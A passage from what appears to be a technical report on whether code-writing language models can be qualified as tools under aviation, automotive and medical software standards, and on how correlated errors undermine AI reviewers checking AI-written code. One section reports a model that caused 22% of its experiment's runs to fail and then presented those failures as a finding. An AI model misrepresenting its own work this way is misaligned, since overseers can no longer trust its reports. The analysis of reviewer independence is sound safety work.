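The Rolls-Royce figures are the strongest evidence for layered checks. They also allow a rough estimate of what would happen if nobody reviewed the code. If the problems that code reviewers caught had slipped through later tests at the same rate as similar problems that the reviewers missed, another 0.3% to 0.4% of all problems would have reached service, in addition to the 4.6% that surfaced there. That is an increase of less than a tenth. The estimate may be too low, because reviewers may be best at finding the faults that tests miss, such as an overflow that needs an unusual combination of inputs.

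Most of that increase would come from mistakes in requirements and design. These made up slightly more than half of what the code reviewers found, even though the reviewers' formal task was to check the code. A person comparing the limiter with its requirement may ask what happens when the flight signal is missing. A tool that only compares the two would not flag that gap. Nobody can say whether a reader of the MCAS code would have asked about the second sensor, but reading the code gives people a chance to notice such things.

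Code review also cost less per problem found than software verification testing in Pickard and Nolan's data. Review took 4% of the cost of verification and found 12% of the problems, while the testing found about the same number for 23% of the cost. Pickard and Nolan weight a problem found in that testing as 25 times as expensive as one found in review, and a problem found in service as 200 times as expensive.

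Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers used code review to spread knowledge and share responsibility for a program, benefits that defect counts don't measure. Only about 15% of the resulting changes in that research corrected how the code functioned. Someone who has read the limiter closely knows why its request must fit in 16 bits. If a new actuator needs 1000 units per degree instead of 500, that person is more likely to realise that doubling every number could cause an overflow.

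Rahman and colleagues warn of an "understanding and ownership debt" when teams accept AI-written code that nobody can explain or take responsibility for. In their survey, 29% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who said so for a human-written change. The long-term harm is still conjecture, because no one has followed such code through years of maintenance. Aircraft stay in service for decades, though, so the engineers who modify their software will often work on code whose authors have left.

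Daniels warns that if nobody knows which parts of the DO-178B process keep aircraft safe, a company could drop an objective that matters and find out only after an accident. People who want to save money argue that some objectives are unnecessary, and some may be. Not knowing which objectives matter also makes it hard to defend any one of them against a cheaper replacement. The argument for caution is therefore much stronger when a project removes a check outright than when it first runs the new check alongside the old one, as Pothon suggests for verification tools.

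## Whether a language model can be qualified as a tool

A project that stops checking its code has to trust whatever wrote that code. None of the three standards has a way to qualify a programmer for this purpose, but DO-178C and ISO 26262 do have ways to qualify a tool. The question is whether a code model could qualify as a tool under either standard.

A code model is a large language model that writes or changes source code. It can be used alone or inside an agent, a program that lets the model run other tools and act on the results. The model contains billions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusted using huge collections of text and code. Given a text, the model uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is. An ordinary program then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the code is complete.

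Suppose an engineer gives the limiter's low-level requirement to a code model as an English sentence, and the model writes the function. Nobody reads the code or tests the function by itself, but the engineers test the whole program against its high-level requirements.

### One use under three standards

When a language model writes code for Level A aircraft software, its output becomes part of the aircraft and could contain an error, so criterion 1 applies and the model must be qualified at TQL-1. The model does the same job as a code generator, and Pothon called code generators and similar tools that produce configuration files or parameter data the main and perhaps only example of criterion 1.

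The applicant could ask for a lower level. DO-330 includes advice on when an authority might agree to one, and Pothon lists two considerations: how much credit the applicant claims, and how likely other activities are to catch the same errors. Neither helps the applicant much here, because the applicant wants credit for the whole review of Level A source code, and the only remaining tests might never use a request of 1000, the case in which a mistyped 500 causes harm.

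In a car, the steering limiter is rated ASIL D. The model could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. No later step checks individual functions for errors, so the company can't claim even medium confidence in detecting them. That gives TD3 and therefore TCL3. LHP, an engineering consultancy, recommends treating the whole AI workflow as the tool and evaluating it this way before assuming that it can pass at TCL1. LHP also rules out some uses until a company has qualified the workflow at TCL3.

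For the infusion pump, the manufacturer should validate the model under ISO 13485, and the risk would be high by analogy with the FDA's criteria. Even after validation, IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to verify each class C unit.

| Use | Classification | Main evidence | Could success replace checks on each function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A, DO-178C | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | The tool's requirements, design, source code and tests | Yes, for most of the source-code review and possibly for the low-level tests |
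| ASIL D, ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | Preferably validation of the tool, or development to a safety standard | Possibly, if the company can justify it to its assessor |
| Class C, IEC 62304 | No levels; validation under ISO 13485 | Evidence that the tool is fit for its use | No |

In theory, the automotive route is the easiest, because a company could try to validate a code model with a large set of trials, without examining how the model works inside. Aviation standards don't allow this at TQL-1.

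### The evidence for TQL-1

A code model has two parts that DO-330 would treat very differently. The program that loads the weights, does the arithmetic and picks the tokens is conventional software. Its developers could write requirements for it, review its source code and measure coverage. The weights determine what code the model generates, and most of the evidence DO-330 requires doesn't exist for them.

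| Evidence at TQL-1 | The program that runs the model | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements, installation and an archived version | Available | Available if the company holds its own copy |
| Complete tool requirements | Available | Missing: nobody can state the rules that turn English into Ada |
| Low-level requirements and architecture | Available | Only the layout of the network; no requirement explains a particular weight |
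| Source-code review | Available | Missing: there is no source code to compare with a requirement |
| Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC | Available | Meaningless: weights contain no statements or decisions |
| Tests against the tool requirements | Available | Possible only for chosen examples |

The lack of tool requirements is the most serious problem, because the rest of the evidence depends on them. A conventional generator's requirements define every translation rule, for example that a comparison block with the constant *k* becomes the expression `input > k`. Reviewers can check these rules, and testers can check that the generator follows them. A developer could write the requirement "the code shall comply with the low-level requirement" for the code model, but this only restates the goal, and a reviewer can't use it to predict what the model will do with a given sentence.

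Testers could reach full MC/DC coverage on the program that runs the model without learning anything about whether the model writes correct limiters. That program executes nearly the same instructions for every fragment, whether the fragment is 500 or 5000, so a handful of prompts would exercise most of its statements.

The developer also has to define how the tool responds to failures. Some cases are easy, such as running out of memory or producing code that doesn't compile. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2025 research agenda, suggests that standards could require developers to monitor the model's confidence as it generates code. This might catch low-confidence guesses, but it would not catch a model that misinterprets "assume the safe condition" with high confidence, as the programmer did in the earlier example.

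The program that trains the model would presumably need TQL-1 too under DO-330's rule for tools that build other tools, because it sets every weight and nobody can verify the weights by reading them. The training data could introduce errors just as easily, for example if thousands of public programs contain the same mistake, but DO-330 has no objectives for training data.

DO-330 lets the user of a commercial tool fill gaps in the vendor's evidence. This helps when the vendor keeps its design secret, but a language model's vendor doesn't have the evidence for the weights either.

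### Varying output

Engineers often give several reasons at once for rejecting language models as tools. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop of the ELISA project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes AI results as approximate, probabilistic and a poor fit for qualification. Charrier, who works at the software company Wind River, also asks how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate its error rates or explain its decisions. These concerns need separate answers, and some are much easier to address than others.

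Variation in the model's output is the easiest problem to address. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces the risks of these models to their randomness. Much of that randomness comes from the program that picks the next fragment of text, usually at random in proportion to the calculated probabilities. A company can make the program always pick the most likely fragment instead. Small differences may remain, because a server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Running a fixed copy of the model on fixed hardware, one request at a time, should remove those differences too.

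A frozen model gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an investigator can reproduce a fault and a tester knows that the tested configuration is the one in use. But if the model wrongly writes 500 for a particular requirement, it will do so every time. Determinism doesn't guarantee correct code, and a tool whose output varied would do no harm if every version of the code were correct.

### Weights that nobody can explain

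Freezing the model doesn't make its weights easier to understand. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, slides from the German company Astra Labs, Seres (2025) describes language models as still a black box, although some techniques can explain individual predictions. Such an explanation might show that the word "flight" strongly influenced the condition in the limiter. It wouldn't show that the model handles every similar requirement correctly, which a reviewer tries to establish for a generator by checking its rules.

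How much this matters depends on the TQL. Reviewers must examine a tool's source code at TQL-1 to TQL-3, so the objection nearly rules out a model that writes Level A, B or C code unchecked. Level D code would need TQL-4, which still requires complete tool requirements. At TQL-5, all the evidence concerns the tool in use, so a project that used a code model only to find breaches of its coding rules, and not to justify skipping other work, would not have to explain the model's weights. The engineers would still have to show by testing that the model meets its operational requirements, which would be much easier with a conventional checker.

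### Open-ended input

A conventional generator accepts a fixed set of symbols joined in permitted ways and can reject anything else, whereas a code model accepts any text. The engineer might write "no greater than 5000", "at most 5000" or "limit to ten degrees", and might also paste in the rest of the design document. Each change creates a new input, and no rule guarantees that the model will treat two sentences the same way when they have the same meaning.

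This seems the most serious objection, because it is why the tool requirements can't be complete and why testing a few examples proves so little. It would remain even if researchers learned to explain the weights reasonably well.

A company could narrow the input by requiring engineers to write each requirement in a formal language, as Airbus does for its unit proofs, and rejecting prompts that contain anything else. That would give testers a defined set of inputs to work through. However, a conventional generator can often translate requirements this precise, and its developer can supply the TQL-1 evidence. A code model might still do something that a generator couldn't when the requirements specify the result but not the method.

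### Frequent new versions

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* also objects that every new version of a model would need requalification, which is slow and expensive. The paper assumes that compilers for safety-critical code must be qualified, which aviation usually does not require, but its objection holds for new versions of tools that do need qualification.

Conventional tools have the same problem. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches C code for violations of stated properties, warns that each release that changes its capabilities may require requalification under DO-330. Companies usually deal with this by keeping the qualified version for the life of the project. A company can do the same with a code model if it has its own copy of the weights. If it rents the model over the internet, the vendor could replace the weights or change the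 hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, so the contract would have to forbid such changes.

The frozen configuration has to include the standing instructions, the documents the agent may look up and the tools it may run, as well as the weights, because all of these can change the code. A new sentence in the instructions could matter as much as a new option on a code generator. A company that keeps all of this fixed loses the benefit of newer models, but that is a commercial drawback rather than a safety objection.

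### How many successful trials are enough

Someone who accepts that the weights can't be reviewed might try to establish trust in the model by estimating its failure rate. They would give it many requirements and have somebody judge each function it writes.

Let *p* be the chance that the model writes a wrong function. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* correct functions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, one needs enough trials that a model with a rate of *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

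(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p*.

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that comes to 29,956 trials with no wrong functions. The last column below shows what each rate would mean for a program of 5,000 functions if the errors were independent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance of at least one wrong function in 5,000 at that rate |
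|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5% |

A model that passed 29,956 trials could therefore still leave an appreciable chance of a fault somewhere in the program. If the model fails once, supporting the same rate takes about 47,400 trials in total. If the company changes the prompt in response, it has a new configuration and must restart the trials from zero.

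Someone also has to decide whether each function is right. If the functions average 20 lines and people read 200 lines an hour, judging 29,956 of them takes about 3,000 hours. In the Rolls-Royce data, code reviewers caught only about half of the coding mistakes. If people judging the functions also miss half of the wrong ones, a perfect score supports a failure rate no better than two in 10,000. A proof tool could judge faster and more reliably, but a company with one could run it on the functions it ships and wouldn't need to qualify the model.

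It isn't clear what failure rate the model should have to meet. Tool qualification under DO-178C is meant to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the processes it replaces. Here those processes are code review and low-level tests, and nobody has published how many wrong functions per 10,000 get past both at Level A. DO-330 has no objective that a measured failure rate would satisfy, so an aviation applicant would have to propose the trials as an alternative method. The trials fit better with the automotive option of validating the tool.

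### Whether the trials resemble the work

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the trials are a random sample of the work the model will do later. A company can collect 30,000 requirements from past projects, but its next aircraft may have different sensors and new functions, and the engineers may phrase requirements differently.

Errors are also likely to cluster. Suppose one requirement in a hundred on the new project leaves something open, as the limiter requirement did about the missing flight signal, and the model gets 5% of those wrong. That alone gives a failure rate of five in 10,000. If the company took its trial requirements from finished projects, where reviewers had already removed such gaps, the model could pass all 29,956 trials and then fail at five times the calculated limit.

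Similar trials are also worth less than different ones. A company could produce 30,000 requirements by changing the number in the limiter, but if the model handles limiters well, this would just test one kind of function over and over. Public collections of programming problems are also weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the answers during training.

Conventional generators can overcome this difficulty. Pothon describes how a project can drop its low-level tests and rely instead on the qualified generator and a check on a representative set of input files. The applicant has to show, using equivalent classes of input, that this is equivalent to testing the real functions. For diagrams, the generator's rules show which inputs belong to the same class. For example, a comparison with 5000 and a comparison with 6000 follow the same rule, so a correct result for one is good evidence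 about the other. For a code model, the company would have to guess which requirements belong in the same class.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates expected of the most critical software, even under favourable assumptions. They also showed that a long run without failures gives only about an even chance of another run of the same length. The same holds for the trials here. Someone who starts by thinking every failure rate equally likely, and then sees *n* correct functions, should put the chance of *n* more in a row at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half. Even this figure assumes that the future work resembles the trials.

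A popular code model has far more service history than any company could collect in trials, and Pothon expects that service history may work better as evidence for tools than for airborne software. But a history is useful only if somebody recorded the failures, and a programmer who accepts a wrong function usually doesn't know it. Most of the history would also come from websites and business software, often with earlier versions of the model. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends confidence from use less strongly than validation, which seems right for code models.

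### Positions taken since 2025

Most people who have written about the question think that a language model cannot be qualified as a tool today. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, gives "no" as the quick answer to whether code written by a language model could satisfy standards such as IEC 61508. This is too sweeping for code that engineers verify fully, since the evidence about the code would then come from their checks, but it fits code that nobody checks.

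Seres took a narrower position in the September 2025 slides for the space industry. The model can remain an unqualified tool if the project tracks everything the model produced and whether a person has reviewed it. Otherwise the model needs qualification under DO-330, which Seres called "currently not feasible for LLMs". Astra Labs sells software that uses language models for process assurance, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* also says that current generative models can't meet the requirements for tool qualification. Qt sells a conventional code analyser, though, and advertises that its analysis engine contains no AI.

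In slides of June 2026, Charrier writes that "we need a human in the loop" until someone updates the qualification standard. This leaves open what the update should contain. An update that merely relaxed the rule that tool requirements must be complete would not solve the problem of open-ended input.

Slotosch, who also worked on the analysis of the 37-tool automotive chain, comes closest to a contrary view. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a tool chain for ISO 26262 in which AI tools design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews, with very few human interventions. The proposal classifies every AI tool and uses conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage to check what the tools produce. It relies on those checks and doesn't claim that a model's unchecked output can be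 trusted. Slotosch describes it as mainly theoretical, without practical experience to support it. Coverage is also a weak check to rely on, since complete MC/DC failed to reveal the 500 in the limiter.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts uses of language models by how autonomously the model works, how much its output affects the product, and how well people can observe what it produced. It concludes that the models can be very useful in engineering safety-critical systems but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards. Using a model to write a Level A function without checking the output is risky by all three criteria.

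The European regulator allows in principle for AI tools to be qualified. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If an organisation uses unverified output for work that affects safety, EASA wants the tool qualified, with a rigour that matches the risk. This applies the existing rule to AI unchanged. The paper doesn't explain what evidence would be enough for a language model, and neither it nor any of the other sources reports that anyone has qualified one.

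### What the standards bodies are writing

Much of the standards committees' work on AI in safety-critical systems concerns AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. By contrast, a code model that wrote the limiter is used only during development, and the software installed on the aircraft is ordinary Ada.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover AI used as a development tool? |
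|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 as a technical report | Yes, though most of it concerns AI inside the product |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation, in three parts | Yes, reportedly with an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due by the end of December 2026 | No |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), includes in its scope the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. ISO/IEC notes that established functional-safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The final draft sorts uses of AI into levels from A to D, and levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during development. B1 applies where the resulting function can make decisions automatically, and B2 where it can't. The limiter acts without human approval, so using a model to write it would seem to fall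 under B1.

This classification helps a company describe its use of AI, but it isn't a qualification procedure. The chapters on verification and risk reduction deal mainly with training data, changing environments and ways to supervise an AI component while it runs. They give an assessor no criteria for deciding whether to accept code that a model wrote and nobody has read.

TS 22440 will be a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it together. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the requirements part from the German standards body DIN, describes that part as covering the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, so its scope includes AI reviewers and test writers as well as models that write code. Companies are to use the specification with the existing functional-safety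 standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* gives the same scope for the guidance part.

The most relevant part of the draft is its annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, from the June 2026 workshop, lists as "Appendix C". The committee hasn't published the annex's text, so it isn't clear whether it offers a way to qualify tools whose output nobody checks or only explains how to classify tools whose output somebody checks. The part with examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. Publishing all three parts won't change DO-330, and an aviation authority would have to decide separately whether to accept evidence based on them.

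ED-324, which the American body SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is aviation's standard for machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as covering AI embedded in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025 EUROCAE and SAE planned to publish it in June 2026, but a first ballot had brought about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in 2027.

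Although ED-324 doesn't cover tools, its limits suggest how cautious the industry is. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and that stop learning before use. In aircraft, it will apply only up to the assurance level that corresponds to Level C software. The committee started from the same problem that blocks TQL-1, which is that people can't directly understand the design inside a trained model or trace it to the functions it is meant to perform. The standard therefore relies more on measured performance and on control of the training data. A future standard for AI tools could do the same, but that would require representative trials for English sentences, which are harder to design than trials for photographs of runways.

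EASA's other work on AI follows a similar division. EASA (2026) opened the third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The additions it announced were further AI techniques and advanced automation in operation, not development tools. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists tools under a separate heading, "Trustworthy AI tools", in the agency's plan for 2024 to 2027.

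## Independence when AI models write the code, the tests and the reviews

A code model can write a function, its tests and a review of both within a few minutes. DO-178C's independence rule works only if a second person interprets the requirement separately. If two engineers each give the requirement to the same model, two people have taken part, but the model's output may be the only interpretation used. One misinterpretation can then affect both the item being checked and the check itself, which the rule is meant to prevent.

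### One misreading in the code, the tests and the review

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant for engineers at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. One example is an ASIL D function that must check that engine speed "remains within the operational range of 800 to 6000 RPM". The paper's code accepts only speeds from 800 to 6000 RPM, including both end values.

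Suppose a code model takes "within" to exclude the ends and writes this instead:

```
if ((rpm <= 800U) || (rpm >= 6000U)) {
    report_out_of_range();
}
```

An engine idling at exactly 800 rpm now sets off a fault report. The engineer asks the same model for tests, and it tries the usual boundary values.

| Engine speed | Correct result | Result the model's test expects | Result from the code |
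|---|---|---|---|
| 799 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 800 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 801 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 5999 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 6000 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 6001 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

All six tests pass and achieve complete MC/DC. If the model then reviews the code against the requirement, it will probably read "within" the same way and report no findings.

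These inputs are as well chosen as the 4999 that exposed the mistyped 500 in the rudder limiter, but the expected results are based on the misreading. More tests from the same model therefore wouldn't catch the error. If someone who took "within" to include the ends had written the tests, the code would have failed at 800 and 6000.

Current models would probably seldom misread such a plain phrase, but they could misread a long requirement with several exceptions in subtler ways. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that if closely related models write and check the code, both may overlook the same fault, a problem they call "correlated blind spots". They therefore keep the two jobs separate, and say a tool for writing tests would have to be kept separate in the same way.

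### How correlation raises the escape rate

Let *a* be the chance that the author misreads a requirement, and *b* the chance that the checker, given the same requirement, would misread it the same way. If the two mistakes are independent, a fault escapes with probability *ab*. When both chances are 1%, that is one function in 10,000. In general,

escape rate = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

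where *ρ* is the correlation between the two mistakes. It is 0 when one mistake gives no information about the other. If *a* and *b* are equal, it is 1 when the mistakes always occur together. The table keeps both chances at 1% and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation | Escapes per 10,000 functions | Share of the author's mistakes that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
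| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the escape rate, and researchers would need tens of thousands of trials to detect a correlation that small. At a correlation of 1, the check catches nothing, even though its error rate is still 1%.

A company can overestimate how well its checker works if it tests the checker only on faults that engineers planted in the code. A checker that misses 1% of those faults could still miss 50% of the mistakes the code's author makes, because engineers plant only the faults they think of.

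Two readers can make correlated mistakes without any contact, because some requirements are easier to misread than others. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of misreading one requirement in a hundred, and a 0.5% chance of misreading each of the rest. Each reader's overall error rate is still about 1%, but both are wrong on about 25 requirements in 10,000, compared with about 1 if their errors were independent.

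### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers once hoped that human programmers would make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs from the same specification, and the finished system runs all of them and takes the majority result. Some advocates also wanted to simplify testing by comparing pairs of programs and assuming that matching outputs were correct.

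John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1984 and published their full results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

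The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For instance, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to a fault in the specification.

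About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and ordinary tests catch one-off mistakes but miss common misconceptions. The same could happen with code models. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass will remove many careless errors, but not a misreading that is also built into its tests.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the problem was small, the programmers were students, the development process was casual and the acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

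In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a voting system compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input, not whether their faults look alike. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults had made programs fail together. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence, and noted that the group's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

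A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then examined 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. According to Knight and Leveson, the group's study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as their own.

Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. The objection about program size has more merit, since their longest program had about 1,000 lines and they said the result might not extend to other problems. But Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment, however large, could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that the most critical software needs.

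In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times in a million tests, while a group of three that voted failed about 40 times, or about one-seventeenth as often. The theory predicted that the group would fail only about once if the programs failed independently. Diversity therefore helped, though much less than predicted, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was useless.

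### Shared errors between language models

Cost used to discourage companies from writing the same program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Whether this helps depends partly on how often the models make the same mistakes.

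*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

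Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and, in the second set, other features of the models. Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same error. If the pattern is real, though, a company that upgrades both the model that writes its code and the model that reviews it will have fewer errors overall, but the reviewer may miss a larger share of those that remain.

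Studies of other tasks have also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

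None of these figures can go directly into the escape-rate formula. A function can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models that both write faulty code may well write different faults. Boundary mistakes are an exception. If a requirement says "within", the range either includes its endpoints or excludes them, so two models that both get it wrong will almost always make the same mistake.

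Direct evidence on code review is more encouraging. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The 3.5% figure also doesn't measure how often a model would miss faults in code it had written itself.

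### Models that favour their own work

An unbiased reviewer can still miss errors it shares with the model whose work it reviews. A model that prefers its own output creates a separate problem, because it may reject better work by someone else. The two problems are hard to tell apart from outside. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Shared errors are enough to cause this pattern without favouritism, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

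A model can also misjudge its own work when there is no rival to compare it with. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and interpreted the results itself. It set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who hadn't chosen the limit might have questioned it before drawing that conclusion.

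A model's preference for its own work is easy to overstate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models choose between two programs without saying who wrote them. They found one clear case of self-preference, in Claude Haiku 4.5, and it disappeared after they removed comments and standardised the formatting and variable names. A company could do the same before an AI review at almost no cost. This would reduce the influence of style, but it would not stop the model from misreading a word such as "within" in a requirement.

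The two problems need different measurements. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) calculates a judge's bias by comparing how many programs it accepts with how many pass their tests. A judge that accepts five wrong programs and rejects five correct ones would show no bias by this measure, even though all ten verdicts are wrong. A better measure for safety is the share of one model's faulty functions that a particular reviewer accepts, which engineers could calculate from the same kind of data.

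### Ranking the separations

The table ranks six ways to separate the check from the author, from weakest to strongest for a mistake about meaning.

| Separation | What it makes independent | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| New session with the same model | The conversation, including the author's reasoning | The model's weights and its reading of the requirement |
| Different prompt | Also the wording and the documents supplied | The weights |
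| Different model from the same company | The weights | Training data and methods |
| Model from a different company | Also the company's training methods | Public training text and common misconceptions |
| Deterministic analyser | The whole method of checking | The property to check, if the same model wrote it |
| Human | Training, experience and responsibility | An ambiguous requirement and common human mistakes |

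Starting a new session keeps the model from defending its earlier reasoning. But if the model is unchanged and the prompt is nearly the same, it will probably repeat any earlier misreading of the requirement.

A different prompt can do more if it also changes what the reviewer sees. An engineer could withhold the code and ask a new session which of the speeds 799, 800 and 801 the requirement allows. Withholding the author's explanation of the code also makes sense. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research by Mitropoulos and others in which the description of a change systematically swayed automated security reviews.

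Switching to a different model changes the weights. Choosing one from a different company should also remove a few more shared errors, but this added benefit appears modest in Kim and colleagues' figures.

A deterministic analyser makes different mistakes from a language model, but it can't interpret English, so an engineer or a model must first translate the requirement into a formal property. If an engineer writes the range as 800 ≤ rpm ≤ 6000, a proof tool will report that the code wrongly rejects 800. If the model that wrote the code also translates the requirement, and writes 800 < rpm < 6000, the proof will succeed despite the error. For properties that don't depend on the requirement, such as the absence of overflow, an analyser is probably a better check than a human reader.

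A person is the best check on what a requirement means, but only if they read it. An engineer can provide a second reading in about a minute by writing down the expected results for 800 and 6000 before seeing the model's work, whereas looking only at a report of six passed tests does not provide one.

### The letter and the purpose of the standards

LDRA's *Aviation Software* interprets DO-178C as calling for separate individuals or teams. None of the four separations between models provides a second person. A project could have a second engineer start the review session and sign the record, so that the record lists someone other than the developer as the reviewer. A careful auditor would probably object that the model did the checking. The project would then have to show that the model's check was equivalent to a person's and, if nobody verified the model's output, qualify the model as a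 tool.

A qualified analyser meets the wording of the independence rule for the properties it covers, and it also serves the rule's purpose if someone other than the code's author specifies those properties. A human reviewer always meets the wording. A different model from another company serves the purpose better than an engineer who signs without reading, though only the engineer resembles the reviewer the rule describes.

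ISO 26262 doesn't require independence for unit verification, so an ASIL D project could use one model for the code, tests and review, though it would still have to justify the evidence. The standard's independence grades for confirmation measures are defined in terms of people and departments, so switching to another company's model doesn't turn a review into an I3 measure.

A company could most easily satisfy the letter of ISO 26262 but miss its purpose when applying the tool rules. It might argue that a second model gives high confidence of detecting the first one's errors, claim TD1 on that basis and avoid qualifying the first model. ZVEI accepts a comparison between two conventional code generators on similar grounds. The evidence that language models share errors makes high confidence hard to defend, unless the company has measured how many of the first model's mistakes the second one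 catches.

### Why correlated reviewers are still useful

A check can catch many faults even when its errors are highly correlated with the author's. With a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier table, the second reader stops about half of the author's mistakes. Voting removed most of the failures in Knight and Leveson's programs, even though the programs shared many of them.

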